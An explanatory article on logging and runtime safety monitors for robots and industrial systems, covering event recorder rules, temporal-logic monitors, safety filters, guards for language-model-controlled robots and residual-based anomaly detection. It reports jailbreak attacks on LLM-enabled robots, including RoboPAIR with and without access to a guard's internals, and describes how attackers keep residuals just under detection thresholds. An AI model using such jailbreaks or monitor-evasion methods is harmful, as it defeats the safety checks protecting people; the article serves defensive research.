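Manufacturers had argued that they needed more memory and larger capacitors. If a crash cuts the power, the capacitors must hold enough energy for the recorder to copy 20 seconds of data from temporary to permanent memory. The campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety replied that the change needed only minor software updates and a little extra memory. The amount of data is small: 20 two-byte signals, sampled ten times a second for 20 seconds, would take 8 kB. Backup power is a better reason for delay, because larger capacitors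 can change the circuit board and its housing. Part 563 applies only to cars that have a recorder, and carmakers warned that the original date might have led some of them to switch recorders off, although the campaigners cited an estimate that over 99% of vehicles have one.

UN Regulation 157 requires cars with automated lane keeping to have a data storage system for automated driving, which records events such as the lane-keeping system switching on or asking the driver to take over. A new UN regulation extends the recording requirement to fully driverless vehicles. A UN forum adopted the text on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The United Nations (2026) notified member countries on 30 July, and the regulation takes effect after six months unless more than a fifth of them object, so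 it was not yet law in early December.

According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle rules, the time-stamped events that the storage system has to record include switching the automation on or off, leaving the conditions it was designed for, and falling back to a safer state. A trigger such as a collision also starts a detailed recording of the vehicle's motion and sensor information. UNECE, the UN commission that hosts the negotiations, lists a correction that makes images mandatory from seven seconds before the trigger to seven seconds after it. A single window of that length would have ended before the Cruise car came to rest, 8.8 seconds after the impact.

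Near misses remain a gap in data recording, and in March 2026 the working group was still discussing how to define them and how recording them would improve safety. But *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026), from the suppliers' association CLEPA, warns that excessive data retention would raise storage costs. Near misses are far more common than collisions, so leaving them out would save storage but discard most of the early warnings.

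Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify when a system may present a risk and monitor it after sale. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and users to keep the logs they control for a suitable period, normally at least six months. The act does not prescribe sensors, sampling rates or clock accuracy, so a log that contains only events may not record a hazard such as wheel slip.

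The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment systems, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products. Cars come under separate vehicle approval laws, so the logging articles do not apply to them directly.

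ISO/IEC 24970 is meant to give developers a common way to log events in AI systems. It describes the capabilities a logging system needs and a shared structure for the information, for use alongside a risk management process. Engineers therefore still choose which physical signals to record based on their own hazard analysis.

### Privacy and control of the data

Recordings that help explain an accident can also reveal how a person drives or how fast a warehouse employee works. The system's owner can reduce this intrusion by recording laser distance measurements instead of video when the measurements are enough, and by deleting clips once the storage period ends.

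Whoever holds the data controls what others can learn from them. In the United States, the Driver Privacy Act of 2015 makes the data in a car's event data recorder the property of the car's owner or lessee, while a manufacturer such as Tesla holds the telemetry that its cars send to it. For automated vehicles, UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* calls for access through a publicly standardised interface, with limits on who can see the timestamps.

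The EU's rules for event data recorders, published on EUR-Lex, exclude the date, time and location from the recording to protect drivers. This can make an investigation harder, because an investigator comparing the recording with street camera footage has no shared clock and has to align the two using an event that appears in both, such as the impact.

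## Writing safety rules that join commands to physical measurements

The warehouse robot may drive at a given speed only if the clear floor ahead is at least as long as its stopping distance, vτ + v²/(2a) + m. At 1.2 m/s this is 0.95 m: 0.30 m for reacting, 0.45 m for braking and a margin of 0.20 m. If only 0.8 m of floor is reliably clear, the monitor must block a command to drive at 1.2 m/s, even though the log entry is the same as when there is enough clear floor.

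The rule takes the speed from the command and the clearance from the laser. Once the robot is moving, the monitor should also check the measured speed and use the higher of the two, because a robot that has just received a command to slow to 0.5 m/s may still be moving at 1.2 m/s. The required distance falls quickly as the robot slows, to 0.46 m at 0.6 m/s. A fixed limit, such as the 10 m in AgentSpec's driving rule, can't adjust to the robot's speed.

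### Signal temporal logic

Signal temporal logic is a formal language for rules about how measured quantities may change over time. The simplest rule is a comparison at one moment, such as "the clearance is at least the stopping distance". Three operators extend comparisons over time:

- **Always:** the clearance is always at least the stopping distance.
- **Eventually within:** the speed falls below 0.05 m/s within 1 s.
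- **Until:** the speed stays at or below 0.5 m/s until the person is at least 3 m away.

A monitor can give a yes-or-no verdict on such a rule or a quantitative one, which also shows the size of any violation. Schirmer (2025) draws this distinction in *Specifying Monitors for Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems*, a thesis on monitors for drones. In signal temporal logic, the quantitative verdict is the robustness score, which is positive if the rule holds and negative if it fails.

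Suppose the robot approaches a pallet at 1.2 m/s, and three laser readings put the clearance at 1.40, 1.10 and 0.80 m. Subtracting the 0.95 m it needs leaves 0.45, 0.15 and −0.15 m. An "always" rule gets the lowest of these as its score, −0.15 m, because it must hold throughout. An "eventually" rule gets the highest, 0.45 m, because the robot only needs enough clearance at some point. For two conditions joined by "and", the score is the lower of their two scores. For "or" it is the higher, and "not" reverses the sign.

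"Until" combines both operations. Suppose a robot must keep to a 0.5 m/s speed limit until a person is 3 m away. Its speed is 0.45, 0.40 and then 0.70 m/s as the person walks away, at distances of 2.0, 2.6 and 3.2 m. The first two speeds are at least 0.05 m/s below the limit, and the third distance is 0.2 m beyond the required 3 m. The score is the smaller number, 0.05. The third speed breaks the limit but doesn't count, because the person is far enough away by then.

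That last score compares metres with metres per second, so its size is hard to interpret. Engineers can address this by first dividing each quantity by its own limit. Here the speed was 10% below its limit and the distance 7% above its minimum, so the distance determines the scaled score rather than the speed. This scaling never changes a score's sign.

A fall in the score from 0.45 to 0.15 m can trigger a warning before the robot breaks the rule. The score also shows how serious a violation is. At −0.15 m, a robot that brakes immediately uses 15 cm of its 20 cm margin and stops 5 cm from the pallet, if the brakes perform as assumed. Gaaloul and Briand, who work on automated tests for machines controlled by software, ask for a graded result instead of a pass or fail. They also want the check to run during the test, so that a resource-intensive test can stop as soon as it fails.

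A single bad reading can determine the score of an "always" rule. To prevent this, the engineer can write the rule so that it is broken only when the clearance stays too short for more than 0.2 s. One stray laser reading then doesn't trigger an alarm, but the alarm for a real violation comes 0.2 s later, after the robot has travelled another 24 cm.

### Checking that a command took effect

Signal temporal logic can also connect an entry in the action log to a measurement. A rule that the robot must stop when told to looks like this:

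always (stop command → eventually within 1 s (speed < 0.05 m/s))

The arrow means that the second part must hold whenever the first occurs. The table gives the robot's true speed after the same logged stop command in three situations. The brakes slow the robot half as quickly on the slippery floor.

| Time after the command | Dry floor | Slippery floor | Command lost on the way |
|---|---|---|---|
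| 0.0 s | 1.20 m/s | 1.20 m/s | 1.20 m/s |
| 0.5 s | 0.80 m/s | 1.00 m/s | 1.20 m/s |
| 1.0 s | 0.00 m/s | 0.60 m/s | 1.20 m/s |
| Robustness score | 0.05 m/s | −0.55 m/s | −1.15 m/s |

The rule needs the robot's speed over the floor. If the brakes lock the wheels on oil, the wheel speed drops to zero, and a rule that uses it will pass while the robot is still sliding. The laser avoids this problem but is noisy. A speed calculated from neighbouring readings has a typical error of 14 cm/s, nearly three times the threshold of 5 cm/s. Measuring over half a second reduces the error to about 3 cm/s but delays the result. A robot that stops on time would appear to fall below the threshold only after about 1.4 s, so the engineer has to allow at least that long.

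### Rules about the future

Half a second after the stop command, the monitor can't yet determine whether the robot will stop in time. Ferrando describes a scheme with three possible answers for an unfinished run: true, false and inconclusive. While the run continues, an "always" rule with no time limit can become false but never true. An "eventually" rule with no deadline can only become true, so "the robot eventually stops" can never raise an alarm.

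With a one-second deadline, the monitor may reach its verdict too late. If the stop command was lost, the robot travels another 1.2 m before the monitor detects a violation. An intermediate rule requiring the speed to fall below 1.1 m/s within 0.4 s lets the monitor detect a lost command sooner, after the robot has travelled only 0.48 m. When the robot does receive the command, it meets this requirement on both floors, slowing to 0.96 and 1.08 m/s. A monitor with a model of the robot's motion could also predict the outcome.

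The engineer also has to decide what happens when a required verdict is missing or inconclusive. Ferrando's software can either let the action proceed (fail-open) or trigger a preventive response (fail-closed). Failing closed is usually better when the command would start a stationary robot moving. If the machine is already in motion, the preventive response needs as much thought as the rule, because an abrupt stop can also cause harm.

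### Monitors on vehicles and drones

In many machines, the components already send each other the measurements that such rules need. *Monitor Based Oracles for Cyber-Physical System Testing* (Kane, Fuhrman and Koopman, 2014) describes a monitor that read only the existing network messages of an automotive development platform. The researchers, who had limited access to the platform's source code, used the monitor with a simulator connected to real vehicle hardware and on logs from a prototype vehicle, and found violations of critical safety requirements.

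Working out what the system intends can be one of the hardest parts of writing these rules. The messages may show that a car's speed request has dropped, but not whether the car is reacting to an obstacle or preparing to turn. To apply a rule such as "if the car is trying to avoid a collision, it must not accelerate", the monitor has to infer when the car is avoiding a collision. If it infers this too often, it raises false alarms, and if it does so too rarely, it misses violations. The best remedy is often an action log that records the reason for each command.

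The researchers also had trouble when the system changed mode. For example, when a car first detects another vehicle ahead, the recorded gap may jump from a default value to 40 m. A rule about how fast the gap may change would treat this as an impossible movement, so the monitor has to wait for a few valid readings after each change before applying the rule.

Reading messages from outside is sometimes the only option, because manufacturers often buy components whose software they can't modify. Kane, Chowdhury and colleagues gave this reason for their approach in a 2015 case study of an autonomous research vehicle. They developed EgMon, which monitors rules that refer to a limited period of future time, and tested it on logs from the vehicle. EgMon reports a violation as early as it can, and it found violations of several safety requirements. Its rules combine true-or-false statements, so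 they don't produce a robustness score.

*RV-ECU* (2016) presents a prototype that checks safety rules on a car's CAN bus, the shared network that connects its control units. It could recover from violations by itself in simple cases, and otherwise with help from software in the other control units. Manufacturers could add rules after selling the car, which the paper illustrates with past recalls.

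More recently, Schirmer tested monitors in flight at the German Aerospace Center. Some checked that a drone stayed inside a geofence, a virtual boundary, and others that it followed its planned path. The tests confirmed that the monitors could protect the flights and check components based on machine learning. A monitor on the drone's computer can read internal data directly and uses the same clock, while one on a separate computer keeps working if the drone's computer fails but has access to less data and must synchronise its clock with the drone's.

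Schirmer's work also makes it easier to connect rules to the task in progress. Many robots run on behaviour trees, which divide a task into steps and specify what to do if a step fails. Schirmer adds rules about time to these trees, so a landing, for example, can have different rules for the approach and the descent. After a flight, an algorithm divides the recording into segments and matches each one with part of the specification. Another finds the smallest change to the recording that would make it satisfy the rules. Schirmer applied both algorithms to drones landing on a ship.

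### Safety filters

A monitor that blocks every unsafe command may leave the robot standing in the aisle when driving a little slower would be safe. A safety filter instead replaces an unsafe command with the nearest safe one. With 0.8 m of clearance, the filter can solve the stopping-distance formula for the speed:

v = −aτ + √(a²τ² + 2a(d − m))

For a clearance d of 0.8 m, the result is 1.04 m/s, so the filter lowers the command from 1.2 m/s to that speed and the trip continues. If the robot can also steer, the engineer must define "nearest", for example by deciding how large a turn is as undesirable as slowing by 0.1 m/s.

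Another common design uses a control barrier function, a quantity h that is zero or positive while the robot is safe. The usual condition, as given by Or, is ḣ + α(h) ≥ 0, where ḣ is the rate at which h changes. This lowers the robot's permitted approach speed as it gets closer to danger. If h is the clearance minus the 0.2 m margin, and α multiplies h by 1 per second, the highest permitted speed towards a stationary obstacle in metres per second equals h in metres.

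| Clearance | Robustness score at 1.2 m/s | Speed after the stopping-distance filter | Speed after the barrier filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 m | 0.45 m | 1.20 m/s | 1.20 m/s |
| 1.10 m | 0.15 m | 1.20 m/s | 0.90 m/s |
| 0.80 m | −0.15 m | 1.04 m/s | 0.60 m/s |

The barrier filter slows the robot earlier and more gently. This simple version assumes the robot changes speed instantly, so a real filter must allow for the delay. Both filters also assume the clearance is correct. Or's recommendation is to record the proposed action, the evidence, the decision and any replacement together. If the log contained only the original command, an investigator would believe the robot had been told to drive at 1.2 m/s.

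Some situations require a sequence of safe actions, such as steering around an obstacle too close to stop for. Pandya and colleagues presented a filter in October 2025 that learns such sequences in simulation. For each proposed action, it estimates how close the car would come to an obstacle or the road edge if it drove as safely as possible from then on. In signal temporal logic, this is the best score the car could still achieve on the rule "always keep clear". If an action would make that score negative, the filter substitutes its own action.

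The small trained model that steered the simulated car better than GPT-5 also raised the success rates of three other language models when the researchers used it as a filter, without retraining it for each. For comparison, they trained a monitor that predicted whether the next action would cause a failure and stopped the car if so. This monitor had the lowest failure rate, but only because the simulation ended at each alarm, which isn't possible for a moving car. Combining it with a separate recovery model helped little, because its alarms often came too late to prevent a crash.

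The filter was also useful when it could only give advice. In another experiment, a language model played a human driver, and the filter advised the driver when the intended action seemed dangerous. Successful trips rose from 45% to 64%, and failures fell from 55% to 25%. When the driver listened only to urgent warnings, failures fell less, from 68% to 57%. The researchers gave the filter the correct steering action, so the experiment tested how well it persuaded the driver. The method also needs a realistic simulator and is trained for one fixed safety rule, so a warehouse with different rules would need a new filter.

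### Guards for robots that follow language instructions

A distance rule isn't enough to keep a robot from blocking an emergency exit. RoboGuard, which Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025) describe in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, starts from general rules written in ordinary language. The researchers used three rules: respect people's privacy, don't physically harm anyone and avoid hazardous areas.

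A language model applies these rules to the robot's current map, which lists regions, objects and the connections between them. For example, if the map shows a person in region 3, the model may write a rule against driving there. The model never receives the user's instructions, so a malicious user can't manipulate it directly through them. A conventional program then checks the robot's plan against the new rules and replaces the plan if it violates them.

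The test covered seven kinds of harmful behaviour, such as colliding with a person or knocking a shelf onto someone. The researchers worded each request in ten ways and tried each wording in three simulated environments, for 210 trials per type of attack. Some attacks used RoboPAIR, a program that searches for prompts that get around a model's safety training (jailbreaks).

| Attack | Unsafe plans without RoboGuard | Unsafe plans with RoboGuard |
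|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Standard jailbreak text | 82.3% | 0.9% |
| RoboPAIR, prompts prepared in advance | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| RoboPAIR, with access to the guard's internal data | not tested | 5.2% |

RoboGuard blocked none of ten safe tasks. On a real wheeled robot, prompts from RoboPAIR produced harmful behaviour every time without the guard and never with it. In a separate test in the office environment, unsafe plans rose from 4.3% to 12.8% when the language model had to write the rules immediately instead of reasoning step by step first. Most remaining failures came from rules the model failed to write, such as one that required recognising that a hammer could also be a weapon.

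The simulations generated the map directly, so they didn't test what happens when the map is wrong. In one real trial, a user told the robot to find a person and collide with them. The map was empty at first, so RoboGuard had no relevant rule and let the robot explore. It blocked the collision only after the robot's sensors had added a person to the map. Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge that the guard needs an accurate map. RoboGuard's rules use linear temporal logic, which can specify the order of steps but not times in seconds or distances in metres, so RoboGuard can't replace a stopping-distance rule.

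Choi, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *EMBGUARD*, trained two small models to judge from a camera image, rather than a map, whether a proposed action is dangerous. For example, if a plant stands above a power strip, watering the plant is dangerous but moving the power strip away is not. The training data contained 15,100 pairs of images and actions, and all the images were generated.

The researchers tested the models on 329 real photographs, roughly half of them paired with a harmless action. The larger EMBGuard model judged 54% of the cases correctly, compared with 56% for GPT-5.1 and 58% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are both much larger. Random guessing would get about half right. On generated images like those in its training data, EMBGuard reached 71%. In a smaller sample of the photographs, people judged 86% correctly and EMBGuard 51%. Models released since then may score higher.

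The larger general-purpose models also raised many false alarms. Gemini 2.5 Pro classified 83% of the harmless cases as dangerous. In simulated household tasks, it flagged 88% of the dangerous steps, but only 22% of its alarms were correct. A warehouse robot that stopped at every such alarm would often stop unnecessarily.

A correct explanation matters as well as a correct alarm. Choi and colleagues gave the guards' warnings to other models that had to choose a safer action. The models' choices matched a human plan in 90% of cases when the warning named the right hazard and type of risk, and in 28% when both were wrong.

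The larger EMBGuard model takes 0.72 s per judgement on a powerful graphics card. If the warehouse robot had to wait for this judgement before braking, its reaction time would rise from 0.25 to 0.97 s and its stopping distance at 1.2 m/s from 0.95 to 1.81 m. EMBGuard is therefore better suited to checking an action before it starts. It accepts only actions described in words, can't detect a hazard outside the camera's view, and has not been tested on a physical robot.

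### Unforeseen hazards and wrong estimates

Rules cover only the hazards that someone foresaw, and they rely on measurements or estimates that may be wrong. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026) make this objection to safety filters in *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World*. A filter needs a predefined set of unsafe states and an accurate model of the machine. It may keep a robot arm clear of a person's body without recognising that handing over a knife can be dangerous.

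Rules about outcomes can cover some hazards that nobody foresaw. A minimum clearance applies equally to pallets, people and a fallen ceiling lamp. But the rule can still fail for an unforeseen reason, such as a glass door that the laser beam passes through.

Engineers can also include known uncertainty in the rule by allowing an action only if it is safe in every state consistent with the evidence. Suppose the last laser reading was 1.30 m, could be wrong by 5 cm and is 0.3 s old. The robot may have driven 36 cm since then, so the monitor can count on only 0.89 m of clearance and should block a command to drive at 1.2 m/s. For the same reason, the monitor treats any part of the aisle that the sensors can't see as occupied. This makes the robot more cautious. If the floor might be slippery enough to halve the braking, the robot needs 1.4 m of clearance even on dry floors.

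This method doesn't help with errors that the range leaves out. On the oily floor, the position estimate is wrong by 12 m, so a rule that uses it to keep the robot out of part of the warehouse will fail. The clearance rule still works because it uses the laser distance directly. Rules should therefore use the most direct measurement of the hazard available.

Kim and colleagues propose two separate checks, one that screens the plan for inappropriate actions and another that enforces physical limits on each movement. A language model that judges plans can't guarantee that the robot will brake in time, so this design would combine the strengths of a guard like RoboGuard with those of a safety filter. Kim and colleagues describe the architecture but don't test it. They also warn against setting a cautious margin for each check independently, because the margins add up.

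When a new hazard appears, engineers can write a rule for it and test it on stored recordings before using it on the robot. After a near miss with the glass door, for example, they could require the laser and an ultrasonic sensor, which detects glass, to agree on the clearance. If the robot had already been recording both sensors, a month of recordings would show how often they disagreed and how many of the resulting alarms would have been false.

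## Modelling how the machine should move

A monitor with a model of a robot's motion predicts each sensor reading from the logged commands and raises an alarm when the readings differ from the predictions by more than noise would explain. It can detect a robot spinning its wheels on oil. A minimum-clearance rule would miss this because a robot that stands still keeps its distance from everything. A dragging brake or a broken drive belt would also cause a mismatch, so the engineer doesn't have to foresee the specific fault.

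### From a command to a predicted reading

The difference between a reading and its prediction is the residual. At 1.1 seconds in the oily floor example, the laser measures 19.99 m to the end wall, and the robot is under a command to drive at 1.2 m/s. The monitor then works out the next residual in four steps:

1. It takes the command, 1.2 m/s, from the action log.
2. It predicts the next state. In 0.1 s the robot should cover 0.12 m, which would leave it 19.87 m from the wall.
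3. It predicts the next reading. The laser measures the distance directly, so this is also 19.87 m.
4. It subtracts the prediction from the actual reading, 20.01 m, and gets a residual of 0.14 m.

Noise in the two laser readings would typically account for only about 1.4 cm, a tenth of this residual.

Control engineers write the model as a pair of state-space equations:

xₜ₊₁ = A xₜ + B uₜ + vₜ

yₜ = C xₜ + ηₜ

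Here x is the state, u is the command, y is the reading, v is the random disturbance to the machine, and η is the random error in the sensor. For the robot, x is the distance to the wall, A and C are 1, and B is −0.1 s, because each metre per second of commanded speed should move the robot 0.1 m closer to the wall per sample. If a machine has several motors and sensors, x, u and y are lists of numbers, and A, B and C are matrices.

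*Challenges and Opportunities in CPS Security* (Ahmed and Zhou, 2020) applies the same equations to the first tank of SWaT (Secure Water Treatment), a small working treatment plant that researchers in Singapore use for experiments. The water level changes at a rate equal to the inflow minus the outflow, divided by the tank's cross-sectional area. The commands to the inlet valve and the outlet pump determine both flows. If the area is 1.5 m², the open valve lets in 3 m³ an hour and the pump is off, the level should rise by 3.3 cm a minute. If the log contains an "open valve" command but the level hasn't changed a minute later, the cause may be a stuck valve, a blocked pipe or a failed level sensor, and the residual alone isn't enough to tell which.

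### The Kalman filter

The robot's prediction started from a single laser reading and inherited its error. A Kalman filter starts from a running estimate instead, which combines the model with all the earlier readings. It also keeps track of the estimate's uncertainty as a variance, P. Li, Ramanan and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning based Covert Attack Identification for Industrial Control Systems*, give it as an example of how model-based monitors produce their predictions. In each round, the filter first predicts:

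x̂⁻ = A x̂ + B u

P⁻ = A P Aᵀ + Q

It then compares the prediction with the new reading and corrects the estimate:

r = y − C x̂⁻

S = C P⁻ Cᵀ + R

K = P⁻ Cᵀ S⁻¹

x̂ = x̂⁻ + K r

P = (I − K C) P⁻

The engineer supplies Q, the variance of the disturbances, and R, the variance of the sensor's errors. The residual is r, and S is the variance it should have when nothing is wrong. The gain K determines how much of the residual the filter adds to its estimate. (The raised T means a transposed matrix, and I is the identity matrix.)

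For the robot, these are single numbers. If the sensor's variance is 1 cm² and the prediction's is 0.25 cm², then S is 1.25 cm² and K is 0.2, so the filter moves its estimate by a fifth of the residual each time.

Because of this correction, the filter partly adapts to a fault. On the oil, each prediction puts the robot another 12 cm too far forward, while the correction pulls the estimate back. The residual grows from 12 cm to 22 cm and then 29 cm, and levels off at 60 cm, where a fifth of it cancels the 12 cm. A residual that large is easy to detect. But if a mild slip adds only 1 cm per sample, and the engineer has set Q so high that K is 0.9, the residual levels off at 1.1 cm, below its normal spread of 3.2 cm. A filter tuned to follow the laser closely estimates position well but detects slip poorly, so the monitor may need its own filter with different settings.

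### Testing one residual, then many

The chi-squared test checks whether a residual is too large to be noise. It calculates

q = rᵀ S⁻¹ r,

which for one sensor is just r²/S. If the noise is normally distributed, q follows a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are sensors, and the engineer can look up the threshold. With one sensor and one false alarm in 10,000 samples, it is 15.1. The first residual on the oil, 12 cm, gives 144/1.25, or 115, so the alarm comes at the first sample. With several sensors, dividing by S also stops the noisiest one from dominating the result.

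Partial slip is harder to detect. Suppose the robot also has a small floor-facing radar that measures the robot's speed. The monitor compares this measurement with the speed it predicts from the command alone, so no filter can adapt to the fault. On a dry floor, the residuals have a standard deviation of 0.05 m/s. On a greasy patch, the robot loses 0.10 m/s, which is about 8% of its speed but only two standard deviations. Most single residuals on the patch are no larger than ones that occur by chance on a dry floor.

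A cumulative sum (CUSUM) test adds up the evidence from successive samples:

Gₜ = max(0, Gₜ₋₁ + zₜ − k)

Here z is the robot's shortfall in speed, measured in standard deviations, and k is an allowance the monitor subtracts at each sample. The monitor raises an alarm when G exceeds a threshold h. The allowance keeps returning G to zero on a dry floor, but G climbs when the robot is on the patch. *Statistical Process Control* (Bourazas, 2026), a set of lecture slides, gives the best allowance as half the shift the engineer wants to detect, so k is 1 here. With h set to 5, a run in which the slip begins at sample 4 might look like this.

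| Sample | Speed shortfall | In standard deviations | Running sum G |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 m/s | 0.4 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.04 m/s | −0.8 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.06 m/s | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.11 m/s | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 0.08 m/s | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| 6 | 0.15 m/s | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| 7 | 0.09 m/s | 1.8 | 4.8 |
| 8 | 0.12 m/s | 2.4 | 6.2 (alarm) |

The chi-squared test with a threshold of 15.1 would have ignored all eight samples, because it needs a single residual of 3.9 standard deviations.

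Engineers choose k and h by looking at the average run length, which SAS, a statistics software company, defines as the expected number of samples before an alarm. It should be long when the machine is healthy and short when something has changed. Siegmund's approximation gives it as

(e^(−2Δb) + 2Δb − 1) / (2Δ²),

where Δ is the average of z minus the allowance, and b is h + 1.166. During the slip, Δ is 2 − 1 = 1 and b is 6.166, so the alarm takes 5.7 samples on average, or 0.57 s. On a dry floor Δ is −1, and the formula gives one false alarm in about 113,000 samples, or 3.1 hours of driving.

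A chi-squared test with the same false alarm rate would need about 138 samples, or 14 seconds, to detect this slip. By then a wheel-based estimate would be off by 1.4 m, compared with 6 cm when CUSUM detects the slip.

Raising h from 5 to 6 adds only 0.1 s to the delay and reduces false alarms to one every 23 hours, which is still too many for a large fleet. Changing the allowance involves a different compromise, which the next table illustrates by comparing two settings with similar false alarm rates.

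| Speed lost to slip | Average time to alarm, k = 1, h = 5 | Average time to alarm, k = 0.5, h = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 m/s | 3.8 s | 2.0 s |
| 0.10 m/s | 0.57 s | 0.72 s |
| 0.20 m/s | 0.20 s | 0.31 s |
| None (false alarm) | 3.1 hours | 3.9 hours |

With the smaller allowance, the test detects mild slip sooner and severe slip slightly later. A monitor can run both tests at once, but this produces more false alarms.

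These figures assume that the residuals are independent and normally distributed, and that the engineer knows their standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 0.06 m/s instead of 0.05, a false alarm comes about every 9 minutes instead of every 3 hours. Errors that persist from one sample to the next, such as those from a rough stretch of floor, add up in the same way as slip. R Documentation's *Compute ARLs of CUSUM control charts* describes a function that calculates run lengths numerically, but the function also assumes normal data. Running the test on many hours of healthy driving gives a better estimate of the false alarm rate than any formula.

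### Errors that stay below the threshold

A residual test can miss a change that happens slowly enough. *Grounds for Suspicion* (Azzam, Pasquale and colleagues, 2021) simulates a chemical reactor in which an attacker adds a slowly growing error to the level readings. The readings are too low, so the controller lets the real level rise. A chi-squared test never raises an alarm, and the reactor overflows 34 hours after the attack begins. Ordinary slow drift in a level sensor could mislead the controller and the monitor in the same way, since both depend on the sensor's readings.

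Ahmed and Zhou show that an attacker who knows the monitor's prediction and threshold can avoid detection by sending readings that differ from the prediction by exactly the threshold. These readings never trigger the alarm, however long the attack continues.

Azzam and colleagues therefore calculate how close the plant is to an unsafe state, and whether an attacker could push it into one without triggering the detector. Their system warns staff when the risk is high, so that they can collect evidence or take precautions. The warning means that the residual test can no longer be relied on to catch a problem in time, not that anything has gone wrong.

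The worst case is an attacker who changes the commands and replaces the readings with simulated ones. Li and colleagues note that such an attack can be undetectable if the attacker controls every sensor and knows the system fully. Their method assumes the attacker controls only one site in a power network. The physical effects spread along the transmission lines, so sensors at other sites can still detect them.

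### Predicting a command's effect before it runs

A monitor can compute a residual only after the machine has moved. For some commands that is too late, so the monitor has to use its model to predict the command's effect before the machine moves.

Alemzadeh, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Targeted Attacks on Teleoperated Surgical Robots*, built such a monitor for RAVEN II, a research robot whose arms a surgeon controls from a console. The robot's own software checks each motor command against fixed limits. The researchers found that a correctly formatted command could still make an instrument jump several millimetres within a few milliseconds, enough to tear tissue. The software's checks often detected such jumps only after they had happened.

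The monitor receives each command before it reaches the motors. It solves equations for the motors and joints to predict where they will be one step later. Surgeons advised the team that a jump of more than 1 mm within 1 to 2 milliseconds was unsafe. The researchers set the alarm limits by running the model 600 times without faults and measuring how fast the motors and joints normally moved. The monitor raises an alarm only if the predicted motor speed, motor acceleration and joint speed are all abnormal. It can then hold the robot in its last safe position or trigger an emergency stop.

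All this has to fit into the robot's control loop, which runs once every millisecond, so the researchers modelled only the three joints that mainly determine the instrument's position and left out the four that mainly determine its orientation. They also solved the equations with a simple method that took 0.011 ms per step, compared with 0.032 ms for a more elaborate one. The model's average error for the arm's sliding joint was 1.3 mm, which is larger than the jump it was meant to detect. However, the monitor uses the predicted change from one step to the next, so an error that stays nearly constant cancels out.

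The team tested the monitor in 3,286 simulated runs with tampered inputs and repeated representative cases on the real robot to check that the robot behaved like the model.

| Tampering | Monitor | Harmful runs flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon's inputs | Motion model | 89.8% | 12.4% |
| | Robot's own checks | 53.3% | 7.7% |
| Motor commands | Motion model | 99.8% | 11.8% |
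| | Robot's own checks | 81.0% | 4.6% |

The motion model caught far more of the dangerous commands but also raised more false alarms. Stopping an operation in one of every eight harmless cases would be hard to accept. However, the harmless runs in this test also contained tampering, which the robot's controller corrected, so the false alarm rate in ordinary surgery may differ.

Power grids have a similar problem. An operator who wants to repair a transmission line sends a command to open its circuit breakers. Suppose two parallel lines each carry 75 megawatts and can each carry 100. Opening one of them puts 150 megawatts on the other and overloads it. At night, when each carries 40, the same command produces an identical log entry but is safe, because the remaining line carries only 80.

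Lin, Slagell and colleagues (2016), in *Runtime Semantic Security Analysis to Detect and Mitigate Control-Related Attacks*, built a monitor that reads commands from the grid's control network and works out which breakers they would open. It then uses the latest measurements to calculate the power flow on every remaining line, and flags the command if any line would exceed its limit. The calculation uses the fact that the power generated at each substation, minus the power consumed there, must equal the power that leaves along its lines. To save time, the monitor adjusts the number of rounds in the calculation to suit each command. On a model of a real grid with 2,736 substations, it took 200 milliseconds, with about 0.78% false positives and 0.01% false negatives. The proposed response uses the existing ability of the grid's protective relays to reconnect a line shortly after it opens.

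The calculation gives the flows after the grid has settled. Lin, Kalbarczyk and Iyer's *Impact of Malicious SCADA Commands on Power Grids' Dynamic Responses* identifies several cases where the settled state looks harmless but the grid oscillates outside its permitted range before settling. Detecting these cases requires a model of how the generators speed up and slow down, similar to the surgical robot's model of its joints but for a far larger system.

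*Challenges and Opportunities in Detection of Safety-Critical Cyber-Physical Attacks*, by Lin, Alemzadeh and colleagues, compares the two monitors, which follow the same principles but have very different designs because they watch different systems. The surgical robot allows its monitor a millisecond, while messages on a grid can take from hundreds of milliseconds to several seconds. A grid is also so complex that an accurate model of its behaviour is hard to build and slow to run. Another obstacle is that manufacturers are often reluctant to share design details with the people who build monitors.

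Both monitors predict what will happen if the machine carries out the command, so neither prediction would have helped the warehouse robot on the oil. Only the residual shows that the robot hasn't moved, so a monitor needs to check the residual as well as the prediction.

### Models learned from recordings

When nobody has the equations, engineers can learn a model from recordings of healthy operation. The smallest step away from pure physics is to choose the form of an equation and fit its coefficients. For the warehouse robot, it might be

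next speed = 0.8 × current speed + 0.2 × commanded speed.

A simple model can predict a machine's next speed from its current speed and the commanded speed. At 1.0 m/s with a command of 1.2 m/s, for example, it predicts 1.04 m/s for the next sample. The model has two coefficients, which can be fitted from a few minutes of varied driving, and an engineer can check whether they make sense. A control invariant for a drone or a rover uses a similar fitted equation to relate the vehicle's next motion to its commands and current motion. Ahmed and Zhou include control invariants among methods that look for relationships that should hold whatever the machine is doing, and report that the developers of the approach tested it on a drone.

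A plant with dozens of sensors needs too many equations to write by hand, so models are usually trained on the SWaT dataset instead. It covers seven days of normal operation and four days in which researchers carried out 36 attacks, such as opening a valve to overfill a tank. It has 946,722 records, about one per second, each with 51 values from sensors, pumps and valves.

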